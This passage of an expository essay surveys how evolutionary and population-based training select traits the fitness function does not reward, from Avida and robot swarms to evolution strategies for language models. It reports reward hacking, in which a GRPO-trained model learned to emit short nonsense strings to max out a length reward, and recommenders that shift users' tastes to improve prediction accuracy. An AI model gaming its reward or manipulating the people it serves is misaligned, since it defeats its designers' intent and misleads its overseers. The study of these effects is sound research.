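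An evolutionary algorithm with fitness-proportional selection has the same threshold if the two types score 2 and 1.5 and broken offspring score 0. An elitist scheme never discards the best candidate, so the fast type keeps at least one working copy, however fragile its offspring are.

### Survival of the flattest

On a fitness landscape, the fast type sits on a tall, narrow peak and the slow type on a lower, broader one. Biologists call the slow type's victory "survival of the flattest". Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated it in 2001 with Avida, a software platform in which self-replicating programs compete for processor time. These digital organisms occasionally make copying errors and can earn extra processor time by performing certain functions.

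*Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, 2005) describes and repeats the experiment. Wilke's team had produced 12 pairs of organisms. The organisms in each pair had a common ancestor, but one had adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The low-rate organism had the higher fitness. The team then let the two compete in a population of 3,600 at various mutation rates. The less fit organism won above a critical rate, which ranged from 0.88 to 3.66 mutations per genome, depending on the pair.

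Comas and colleagues suspected that the starting conditions had influenced these figures. Avida gives every organism a random priority at the start so that they don't all request the processor at once. The original study had used one fixed set of priorities for all the competitions within a pair. Comas and colleagues got similar critical rates when they did the same. When they drew new priorities for each competition, the average critical rate rose from about 1.4 to 2.0. The rate rose in eight of 11 pairs, stayed the same in two, and fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in the other. A twelfth pair showed no clear pattern.

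The repetition therefore supports the effect but suggests that the exact thresholds are unreliable. It also weakens the case for applying them to viruses, because estimates for RNA viruses are usually about one mutation per genome or fewer, which is below most of the corrected thresholds. Comas and colleagues also varied population size from 250 to 10,000 and found that it had no consistent effect.

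### Robustness as a part of fitness

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) argue in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that survival of the flattest is ordinary natural selection, although the phrase suggests an exception to survival of the fittest. They define a type's effective fitness as its replication rate multiplied by its mutational robustness. In the example with *u* = 0.8, the slow type is fitter because its effective fitness is 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26, while that of the fast type is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72.

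Tejero and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the "error catastrophe", in which a high mutation rate makes a population lose its fastest-replicating sequence. Biologists have often described this as mutation overpowering selection. In one of their examples, the fastest sequence has 20 digits and replicates at rate 10, while all others replicate at rate 2. If each digit has a probability *q* of being copied correctly, the fastest sequence has an effective fitness of 10*q*²⁰. The others have an effective fitness of about 2, because a further mutation almost never changes how fast they replicate. The fastest sequence loses its advantage when *q* falls below about 0.923. Selection still operates below that value, but it favours the mutants.

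This is a good reply to the claim that robustness competes with fitness in nature. But an evolutionary algorithm's fitness function usually measures only the first factor in the product. A designer who relied on the fitness function would expect the type that scores 2 to win, and would be wrong whenever *u* is above 0.385.

Robustness also passes both tests for an implicit objective. It spreads even though the robust type scores lower, and it stops spreading if the designer removes the cause by lowering the mutation probability below the threshold.

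### The mean score of a cloud

In some evolution strategies, robustness has a more direct influence. One popular version keeps a single vector of parameters, θ. In each generation it draws *N* vectors of normally distributed noise, ε₁ to ε*ₙ*, and scores the candidates θ + σε*ᵢ*. The spread σ sets how far the candidates lie from θ. The algorithm then discards the candidates and moves θ towards the ones that scored well:

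**new θ = θ + (α/*N*) × sum of *Z*ᵢεᵢ**

Here α is the step size, and *Zᵢ* is a candidate's score minus the generation's mean, divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

It is natural to assume that this climbs the fitness function *f* at the point θ. It actually climbs the mean score of the whole cloud of candidates around θ:

*J*(θ) = mean of *f*(θ + σε)

To see why, write *p*(*x*) for the probability density of drawing candidate *x*. Moving θ changes the density but not the scores, so the slope of *J* is the integral of *f*(*x*) times the slope of *p*(*x*). The slope of *p* equals *p* times the slope of log *p*, and for a normal distribution the slope of log *p* is (*x* − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. So:

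**slope of *J* = mean of *f*(θ + σε) × ε/σ**

The update estimates this average from *N* samples. Subtracting the mean score leaves the expected direction unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the step length.

In an example with two peaks, the score near the top is 10 − 50*x*² for one and 9 − 5*x*² for the other, where *x* is measured from each peak's own centre. The peaks are far enough apart that a cloud can cover only one of them. A cloud centred on a peak with standard deviation σ has a mean *x*² of σ², so its mean score is 10 − 50σ² on the taller peak and 9 − 5σ² on the flatter one. The taller peak has the higher mean score at σ = 0.1 (9.5 against 8.95), but the flatter peak has the higher mean score at σ = 0.2 (8.8 against 8.0). The two means are equal at σ = √(1/45), or about 0.15.

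The threshold shrinks as the number of parameters grows. If 100 parameters all had these curvatures, the losses would be 100 times as large, and the flatter peak would have the higher *J* once σ exceeded about 0.015. Even then, a run that starts beside the taller peak may stay there, because the algorithm follows the local slope of *J* and doesn't compare distant peaks.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, showed the difference on a donut-shaped landscape. Scores rise towards the centre of a smooth hill, but a small hole around the summit scores zero. With a spread of 0.16, the strategy placed θ in the middle of the hole, because most of the cloud then lay on the high ring around it. With a spread of 0.04, it moved θ far enough out for the cloud to largely avoid the hole. With a spread of 0.002, θ settled at the edge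 of the hole, close to where an ordinary slope-following method ended up.

The experiment combines both tests. The strategy raised the mean score of the cloud while lowering the score at θ, but stopped doing so when the spread became tiny. A designer who deploys the final θ from the widest setting is therefore deploying the worst point on the hill.

A wide spread can also help. On a landscape where small peaks lead towards a larger one, Lehman and colleagues found that a spread of 0.16 carried the search past the small peaks, while a spread of 0.002 left it stuck on the first. But on another landscape, where the path to higher scores kept narrowing, a strategy with a spread of 0.12 could not follow the path far because too much of the cloud fell off the sides.

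### Humanoid walkers

Lehman and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a realistic task, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk quickly without wasting energy. Each controller was a neural network with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten with an evolution strategy, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows an estimated gradient and adds no noise to the weights. All the networks they compared scored about 6,000, a standard threshold for competent walking.

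For each network, they made 1,000 copies with noise added to all the weights and tested every copy 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the copies divided by the score of the original. The evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than the others. They even held up better than the genetic algorithm's networks did under the much smaller mutations used in that algorithm's training, which had a spread of 0.00224 instead of 0.02.

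Mutation does not guarantee robustness. The genetic algorithm's networks were less robust than TRPO's, although TRPO had never exposed its networks to random changes in their weights. This is possibly because the genetic algorithm bred only from the top 5% of each generation, so a fragile parent could do well if a few of its many offspring were excellent. The evolution strategy instead uses the scores of all its candidates. The experiment did not test this explanation.

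It also did not isolate the spread as the cause of the difference, because the three methods differ in many other ways. Repeating the evolution strategy with a smaller spread could test this, but Lehman and colleagues point out that walking scores vary so much between trials that noise could hide the effects of small perturbations.

### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

If exploits of the scorer sit on narrow peaks, an evolution strategy with a wide enough spread should tend to avoid them. Qiu, Gan and colleagues make this argument for language models in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, first appeared September 2025). They adjusted all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 candidates per generation, and reported that the method was less prone to exploiting its reward than reinforcement learning.

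The evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the target was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks. The comparison method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

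Under GRPO the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols. A strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. The evolution strategy had no such penalty and produced no nonsense, even though its rewards were about as high. At a reward of about 0.91, the model's answers also diverged less from the original model's under the evolution strategy (0.81 on average) than under GRPO (1.59).

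The evidence is limited to one model, one task, and four runs per setting. The main comparison includes eight runs of the evolution strategy. Eight runs without an exploit are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true exploit rate as high as 31%.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that an exploit is seldom surrounded by good solutions in parameter space, so a method that optimises a cloud of parameter settings has trouble converging on one. The second is that GRPO makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to produce a nonsense symbol that raises the reward, whereas the evolution strategy perturbs the weights once and then generates each answer without further randomness.

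The first explanation depends on exploits being fragile, and there is no general reason to expect that. A model that has collapsed into printing short junk might keep doing so after almost any small change to its weights. The exploit would then sit on a broad peak in reward, and a wide spread of perturbations would favour it. A direct test would perturb both the models that learned to print nonsense under GRPO and models that earn similar rewards without exploits, then compare how much reward each group lost.

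Later work also complicates the idea that the search settles in flat regions. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same kind of training on number puzzles. For most of a run, all 30 perturbed models scored worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. The perturbed models' relative scores still indicated which directions were better, and averaging over all 30 reduced the noise.

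Before training, perturbations of the usual size hardly changed the average score. After 500 generations on 4×4 Sudoku, they lowered it by several times its standard deviation. The search had therefore reached parameters that scored higher but were more sensitive to noise. This is consistent with maximising the mean score of the perturbed models around θ, which can rise even as it falls further below the score of θ itself. A model trained this way is therefore not necessarily robust, and the result gives little support to the idea that robustness prevented the exploits.

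When Dailey and colleagues cut the spread from 0.001 to 0.00025 or less, more of the perturbed models beat their parent, but training made much less progress. If no exploits appeared in such a run, that might only be because the model had learned so little.

### Drift in directions the score ignores

The follow-up studies of 2026 mostly compared accuracy and forgetting rather than exploits, and they disagree on accuracy. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by four points or less but once by 22. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) found the evolution strategy ahead on all four tasks after 300 generations, by between 1.5 and 5.2 points.

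The results on forgetting are more relevant here because they concern unintended changes. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and tested it throughout on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 generations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

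Hoy and colleagues explain this movement as a random walk. A language model has billions of weights, and most directions in that space have almost no effect on the training score. Along such a direction, the scores contain no information about which way to go, so the update is pure noise with a variance of α²/*N* per weight. After *T* generations with *d* weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

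**α²*Td*/*N***

With their settings (α = 0.00075, *N* = 30, about four billion weights), this predicts a distance of 87 after 100 generations and 173 after 400. They measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO's distances at the same stages of training were 1.0 and 1.8.

This drift resembles the chance spread of gene variants that don't affect survival, and neither selection nor variation bias causes it. Drift and robustness both involve flat regions of the landscape, but these regions are flat only for the score used in training. A weight that has no effect on Countdown may matter a great deal for answering questions about history. Robustness on one task therefore doesn't protect abilities that the fitness function doesn't measure.

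When Hoy and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train a model on four tasks in succession, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while with GRPO it rose to 78.3%. After the first task, accuracy was 77.0% with both methods, which fits the idea that damage builds up with distance. Not every other ability suffered, however. The evolution strategy raised the model's score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

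In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the claim that large drift necessarily causes forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, but performance on other tasks generally held up. They trained three of these models on school mathematics and gave them 32 attempts at each question in five other areas. For all three models, the average share of questions with at least one correct answer rose under the evolution strategy and fell under GRPO.

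They also undid the smallest weight changes in each trained model. Removing 78% to 93% of the changes left accuracy on the target task broadly stable, as one would expect if most of them were random drift.

Ba and colleagues attribute the earlier finding of forgetting to overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples and measured forgetting with one model and one test. Overfitting may be part of the answer, but Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task and saw none when they trained on each task separately. Training one model on datasets of different sizes, and measuring its other abilities over the same number of generations, would test the overfitting explanation.

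Judging by the random-walk formula, a designer can reduce drift in the meantime by using more candidates or stopping early. Doubling the number of candidates halves the expected squared drift but doubles the computation per generation, whereas stopping early requires no extra computation. Hoy and colleagues saw marked drops in performance on earlier tasks with 300 generations per task, but much steadier results with 100. *Hyper-ES* (2026) instead confines the search to a small space built from directions known to reduce the loss.

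### Mutation rates that evolve

In all the evolution strategies above, the designer fixes the spread. In many other algorithms, each candidate carries its own mutation rate or step size, which its offspring inherit with small changes. Designers hope selection will find a good value, but a lineage can protect its offspring by mutating less. Lehman and colleagues point out that this is a trivial way to be robust and can leave a population unable to improve.

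In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) measured how far evolved mutation rates fall short of the best rate for long-term adaptation. They first ran Avida 50 times at each of 15 fixed rates between 0.00001 and 10 mutations per genome per generation. After about 15,000 generations, a rate of about 4.64 produced the highest fitness. They then let the rate evolve, starting from either 0.001 or 10.

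Both sets of populations ended up with mutation rates orders of magnitude below the best rate, 4.64, even though those that started at 10 passed through it. Final fitness, on a logarithmic scale, averaged 4.6 in the populations that started at 10, 1.2 in those that started at 0.001, and 14.5 in those with the rate fixed at 4.64.

Short-term selection causes the decline. Harmful mutations reduce a lineage's numbers in the next generation, while a useful mutation may take hundreds of generations to appear. If 10% of mutations were lethal, for example, a lineage with an average of 4.64 mutations per offspring would lose 37% of its offspring every generation, while a lineage that never mutated would lose none. If the two started in equal numbers, the lineage without mutations would make up 99% of the population in ten generations, and any later improvement in the other would come too late.

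Clune and colleagues saw this in competitions between organisms that differed only in mutation rate. Organisms with a rate of zero drove those with a rate of 4.64 extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Organisms with rates of 1.0 or 2.15 also beat those with a rate of 4.64 every time, within 800 generations.

How long a lineage has to wait for a useful mutation depends on the fitness landscape. To test this, Clune and colleagues replaced Avida's usual rewards with a rule that based fitness on how many copies of one instruction an organism contained. The environment alternated between a season that favoured many copies and one that favoured few, so populations always had something to adapt to. In some versions, intermediate numbers of copies had the lowest possible fitness, which created a valley that lineages had to cross by mutation to get from one peak to the other.

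With no fitness valley or a narrow one, populations evolved mutation rates close to the best fixed rate and reached slightly higher fitness than populations held at that rate. As the valley widened, the best fixed rate rose but the evolved rate fell, eventually by orders of magnitude. Valleys seem to cause the problem, because short-term and long-term success favoured similar rates when the experimenters removed the valleys.

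In another experiment, organisms with a mutation rate of 0.24, the best fixed rate for a valley of width three, competed for one season of 300 generations against equal numbers with a lower rate. In half of the contests, all the organisms began on the lower peak. In the other half, one organism with the higher rate began on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for a crossing and changed nothing else. The table shows how many of 250 contests each side won outright.

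| Lower rate | All on lower peak: 0.24 won | All on lower peak: lower rate won | One already across: 0.24 won | One already across: lower rate won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | 2 | 249 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 149 | 24 | 242 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 185 | 12 | 229 | 1 |

The lower rates almost never won once the wait was gone. Even with the wait, they won less than 10% of contests, which seems hard to reconcile with the steep decline in the long runs. Clune and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. Every change of season brings another wait, which gives a lower rate another chance to take over. Each win by a lower rate also makes the next one easier, because a population that mutates less takes longer to cross the valley.

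The mutation rate declined under a range of conditions. In the full Avida environment, it still fell with a different ancestor, with more or fewer rewarded functions, and when increases in the rate were more common than decreases. In the simple landscape with a valley of width three, varying the frequency of mutations to the rate itself across four orders of magnitude changed how fast the rate fell but not its final level.

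A low mutation rate therefore behaves like an implicit objective on landscapes with wide valleys. It spreads even though it leads to worse scores in the long run, and this tendency largely disappears without the valleys. A designer can stop the rate from falling by fixing it or setting a minimum, and rewarding new behaviour may also help. But a fixed rate has to be chosen well, and finding a good one in Avida took 750 runs.

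## Candidates that change the conditions of their own selection

Candidates can change some conditions of their own selection, while the designer may fix others, such as the mutation rate. Their behaviour may affect which of them meet and reproduce, how long they live, or what task they face next. A trait can then spread because of its effect on those conditions, even if the fitness function does not reward it.

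### Robots that evolve while they work

Engineers usually evolve a robot's controller before they put the robot to work. In embodied evolution, a group of robots keeps evolving its controllers while it works. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) defines the method by this feature and two others: no central authority chooses the parents, and the whole population evolves in the same place at the same time. Each robot runs one genotype at a time and exchanges genotypes with other robots it meets.

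An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can choose a high-scoring candidate as a parent wherever it is, but here a robot that does its job perfectly leaves no offspring if no other robot is nearby. Bredeche and colleagues therefore treat mating as an extra selection step, alongside the choice of parents and the replacement of old candidates.

One such algorithm, mEDEA, has no fitness function at all. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, designed it for robots that must survive in places their designers know nothing about. Every robot repeats three steps:

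1. For a fixed lifetime, it moves around, broadcasts its genotype over a short range and stores any genotypes it receives.
2. It then deletes its own genotype.
3. It picks one of the stored genotypes at random, mutates it and starts a new life with it. If it has received none, it stands still until another robot passes by.

Although each robot picks at random, some genotypes reach more robots than others. Suppose every robot has stored four genotypes. The expected number of offspring is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5 for a genotype that reached six robots, and 0.5 for one that reached two. This selection disappears if every robot meets every other robot. In a population of 100, each genotype would then be stored by 99 robots, each choosing among 99 genotypes, so the expected number of offspring would be exactly one for every genotype.

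Bredeche and colleagues ran mEDEA on 100 simulated robots for 75 generations, then changed the rules so that robots had to collect food to keep moving. The population died out in only 3 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robots' energy gains and losses roughly balanced, so they were collecting about enough food to survive rather than as much as they could. Collecting more might have left them less time to meet other robots.

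Because there was no score to show whether the robots had improved, the researchers made genotypes from different generations compete. They took one genotype from each of ten generations, loaded each into ten robots, switched off mutation and ran the competition for 100 generations. The genotypes from later generations took over more robots on average.

### Gathering at a useless sun

In another experiment, the robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" at one end of an empty arena. The sun supplied no energy and had no other direct effect, and every 50 generations it moved to the opposite end. Bredeche and colleagues tried 213 combinations of population size and broadcasting range, and classified one run of each by hand. In 59% of these runs the robots went towards the sun, in 8% they gathered on the side away from it, and in 3% both behaviours coexisted. In another 10% the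 robots showed other or changing behaviour, and in the remaining 20% they died out. With at least 50 robots, 85% of runs ended with the whole population going towards the sun.

The sun was useful only as a place where robots met and so spread their genotypes. The far side of the arena would work equally well if enough robots already gathered there, which may be why some populations settled on it.

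Bredeche and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 20 real robots. The arena was so small that one robot could meet all the others, which would have removed the selection pressure. They therefore let each robot store only the first 17 genotypes it received, which favoured robots that met others quickly. In the trial they describe in most detail, most of the robots gathered at the sun. After an experimenter moved the sun, the number of active robots fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots slowly moved to the new position. Such behaviour was less stable than in the large simulated populations, and sometimes broke down without any change in the arena.

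Removing the sun would remove the habit of gathering there. But mEDEA cannot show whether the habit would survive if it lowered a candidate's score, because it sets no task on which to score candidates.

### Adding a task to survival

Performance on a task can improve without any reward for it. Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, counted the food items that 50 simulated robots drove over. Even when the robots picked genotypes at random, they collected more food over the generations. They did so by accident while travelling in search of mates, not by steering towards food. In Sober's terms, there was selection of food collectors but selection for travel. When the robots picked genotypes by the amount of food collected, they evolved to steer towards it. Having each robot always take the best genotype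 on its own list worked better than gentler selection, possibly because the separate lists already kept the population diverse.

MONEE adds a task to mEDEA in a similar way. In *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014), 100 simulated robots collected green and red pucks by driving over them. At the end of its life, each robot becomes an "egg", which stays still for 200 time steps and receives genotypes from passing robots. Each genotype comes with a count of the pucks its robot has collected, and the egg is more likely to pick one with a high count. The environment therefore determines which genotypes reach an egg, and performance on the task affects which of these the egg uses.

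Over 64 runs, robots using MONEE collected far more pucks than robots whose eggs picked genotypes at random. Both groups made about 40 genotype deliveries per 1,000 time steps. Early in a run, the robots that left offspring were mainly those that travelled far. Later, the number of pucks they collected mattered more. But collecting pucks requires travel, so Haasdijk and colleagues could not say how much each contributed to selection.

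The environment can also favour a trait that works against the designer's aims. In one version, a robot's speed depended on how specialised it was. A robot that collected only one colour of puck moved at full speed, while one that collected both equally moved at half speed. Specialists therefore reached more eggs as well as more pucks, and most populations ended up collecting one colour almost exclusively.

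Haasdijk and colleagues countered this with a "market" that makes credits of the scarcer colour worth more. For example, if the genotypes in an egg come with 30 green credits and 10 red ones, each red credit counts three times as much as a green one. With the market, populations collected the two colours in roughly equal numbers. Robots still collected a considerable number of red pucks even when each green puck earned 100 times as many credits. But when the researchers raised the penalty for mixing colours so far that robots had to specialise, most populations again concentrated on one colour despite the market.

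In both versions, a robot could collect pucks without shortening its life. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, made the pucks poisonous, so that each one collected removed a fixed percentage of the robot's remaining lifetime. At a poison level of 20%, a robot that started with a lifetime of 2,000 time steps and immediately picked up five pucks would have 655 left.

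The robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when eggs picked genotypes at random, but went on collecting pucks when eggs compared puck counts. In the latter case, the number of pucks they collected per time step of active life eventually reached about the same level with up to 20% poison as with harmless pucks, and was appreciably lower only at 50%.

Haasdijk had not expected selection for the task to outweigh selection for long life so clearly, since a short-lived robot reaches fewer eggs. But a robot's expected number of offspring is the number of eggs it reaches multiplied by its chance of being selected at each one. A cautious robot that reaches ten eggs with a 10% chance at each can expect one offspring, while a busy collector that reaches only four with a 50% chance at each can expect two. In this setting, the implicit objective of living longer was too weak to override a task that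 moderately shortened robots' lives, but it shaped behaviour as soon as the task was removed.

### A survival rule that punishes mating

In embodied evolution, the population size can also change, and a rule meant only to control numbers can affect which traits spread. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) simulated four-legged robots on a 25-metre square whose opposite edges were joined. Each run began with 30 robots, and the fitness function measured how well a robot moved. In most of the experiments, robots could mate only inside small circular zones, and a zone moved after each mating. A run stopped early if the population died out or reached 100 robots.

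| Survival rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Keep the robots with the highest scores | All 20 runs finished |
| Risk of death depends on age | Of 192 runs, 182 died out and 10 exploded |
| Death when energy runs out, robots steer towards their nearest neighbour | Every run exploded within ten generations |
| Death when energy runs out, robots steer towards moving zones | Nearly all died out with few zones, most exploded with many |
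| Risk of death rises with crowding | Of 270 runs, 262 finished, but scores fell |

The age and energy rules failed because they did not make births and deaths balance. With 15 mating zones, the energy rule led to extinction in 45% of runs and explosion in 55%. Peterson and colleagues introduced the crowding rule to connect the death rate to the number of robots nearby. Each robot's risk of death per generation was

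**0.01 + 0.1 × (1 − e^(−*ρ*/*ρ*c))**

where *ρ* is the local density and *ρ*c is a threshold that the designer sets. A neighbour adds almost 1 to the density if it is very close, 0.61 if it is 3 metres away and 0.14 if it is 6 metres away. With a threshold of 3, a robot on its own has a 90% chance of surviving ten generations. With five neighbours 3 metres away, it has a 47% chance.

The rule controlled the population size well, but it made robots more likely to die in crowded areas, and robots had to gather to mate. Those that moved well reached the mating zones, where they were more likely to die. Offspring also started within 3 metres of their parents, so every birth made the parents' surroundings more crowded. Peterson and colleagues think the rule favoured mediocre movement.

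That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. Robots that moved badly lived longer but could not reproduce, so their traits would not necessarily spread. The crowding rule and the choice of parents also ignored scores, so mutation could have damaged the controllers with little or no selection against the damage. A control that killed the same number of robots at random would help separate the two causes.

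Peterson and colleagues suggest limiting births instead of killing robots that reproduce, for example by capping the population of each zone or requiring a minimum energy for mating. Keeping the highest scorers also works, but location then has no effect on survival.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

Behaviour can also change the task. A news service scored on how well it predicts which articles people will click can raise its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to guess. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's input data that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

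Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a system learns:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance.
- It is **hidden** if the learner would not.
- A learner **pursues** the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

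The news service has an incentive to drive readers away if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive is hidden from a learner that accounts for only the current click, because it does not link today's recommendation to tomorrow's visitors. Even a revealed incentive may have no effect, for example if it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the performance measure stays the same. Krueger and colleagues show this with population-based training, a method from 2017 that combines ordinary learning with evolution. Several learners train in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, the method compares their performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate, and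 training resumes.

### A game against one's past self

The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move. The learner cannot see that move, but its reward depends on it.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | +1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability *q* therefore earns an average of (*q* − 1)/2 per step, which is 0 if it always cooperates and −1/2 if it always defects.

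Krueger and colleagues trained each learner to maximise only its present reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Training for present reward makes sense because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to change its own future data. Without population-based training, the learners almost always defected.

Population-based training favours cooperation, even though ordinary training pushes every learner towards defection. By the end of an interval, a learner that has been cooperating usually benefits from its own earlier cooperation, so it tends to outscore one that has been defecting. The method then copies the cooperator.

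Krueger and colleagues also consider five learners, A to E, with an interval of one step and no ordinary training. All of them cooperate until A switches to defection. Following the rewards through shows how cooperation returns:

| Step | A | B | C, D and E | Replacement after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A's copy replaces B |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | B's copy replaces A |
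| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | C's copy replaces A |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | C's copy replaces A again |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | C's copy replaces B |

B then receives a reward of −1 for its last defection, and from the next step all five earn 0 again. Defection spread to one other learner because its benefit was immediate, then disappeared once both defectors were affected by their own past moves.

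In the full experiments, with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, cooperation was most common when intervals were short and populations were large. Short intervals give selection more chances to counteract ordinary training. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the method can then copy.

In a second test, learners predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero. The best immediate prediction for each was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the variation in the other on the next step. Ordinary training again produced the intended behaviour, while population-based training with many learners often led to predictions above 0.5.

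In the game, cooperation raises the average score that population-based training compares, so its spread is closer to an exploit of a fixed scorer than to a trait that spreads despite a lower score. Unlike in such an exploit, the learner changes the conditions under which it earns its next score. Under the same reward table, learners defected or cooperated depending on whether the designer added selection between them.

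### Separating two causes

Selection between learners might reveal the incentive because it compares them over a longer period than they are trained to optimise. But population-based training also produced cooperation with an interval of one step, when the two periods are the same. Krueger and colleagues suspected a second cause, a correlation between a learner's current behaviour and its previous move. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time as well, so cooperators tend to be in the better situation.

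They tested each cause with an algorithm that had only one of the two properties. To test the longer interval, they replaced the copying step with a method that adjusted the learners to increase their total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as this explanation predicts.

An experiment tested the correlation using Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. A single learner ignored future rewards and tried a random action 10% of the time. Because a move usually follows another of the same kind, the estimates give extra weight to the two table entries for repeated moves, −1/2 for defection and 0 for cooperation. This can hide the immediate advantage of defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and the habit persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

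Q-learning produced this result only from a special start, and otherwise always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −1/2 and set its previous move to cooperation. The correlation can therefore cause cooperation on its own, but the result is weak evidence of how often it would do so in practice. These runs had only one learner, so they also show that cooperation doesn't always need selection between candidates.

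### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. With three learners and three copies, for example, each learner moves to the next copy after every step and returns to its first after three steps. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of replacement, no learner is in the same copy twice before the next round.

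Under context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the game still gives up 1/2, but the extra reward of 1 on the next step goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating helps a competitor, so population-based training is less likely to copy cooperators. Context swapping brought undesired behaviour close to its ordinary level in both small tests, and no Q-learning run with swapping ended in mostly cooperative play. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. In a population that small, the next learner to arrive may often be a copy of the one that cooperated, so some of the benefit would still go to the cooperator's copies.

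If all the learners defect, each earns −1/2 per step, compared with 0 if they all cooperate. A designer who judged context swapping by average reward would therefore think it had made the learners worse, although they now behave as intended.

### More accurate predictions, different users

Krueger and colleagues then built a simple model of a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, the recommender predicted what a visitor would click and put one article at the top. Seeing that article made users of the visitor's type more interested in its topic. It also changed how often they came back, depending on how much they liked the article.

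The experiment consisted of 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without it, with 20 recommenders in each trial. Population-based training compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps and copied the best ones. Each recommender had its own copy of the user population. These copies started out the same but changed over time.

With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also changed more overall, and the mix typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training might have caused more change simply by making the recommenders more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in users above 60% accuracy, but with smaller changes at low accuracy. They infer that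 only fairly strong recommenders could take advantage of the incentive.

When Krueger and colleagues combined context swapping with population-based training, it did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. Used alone, it mainly made learning harder. The user populations drift apart, so a recommender that has learned the tastes of one may then have to predict the clicks of another. This problem does not arise in the game, where every copy of the environment has the same rules and a good move in one is a good move in all.

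### Tests built to show the effect

One objection is that Krueger and colleagues built these environments so that changing the data would improve performance. They acknowledge that users in the news model change "by construction" and call the model "an extremely crude representation of reality". Its results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on letting that mix change faster than users' individual interests.

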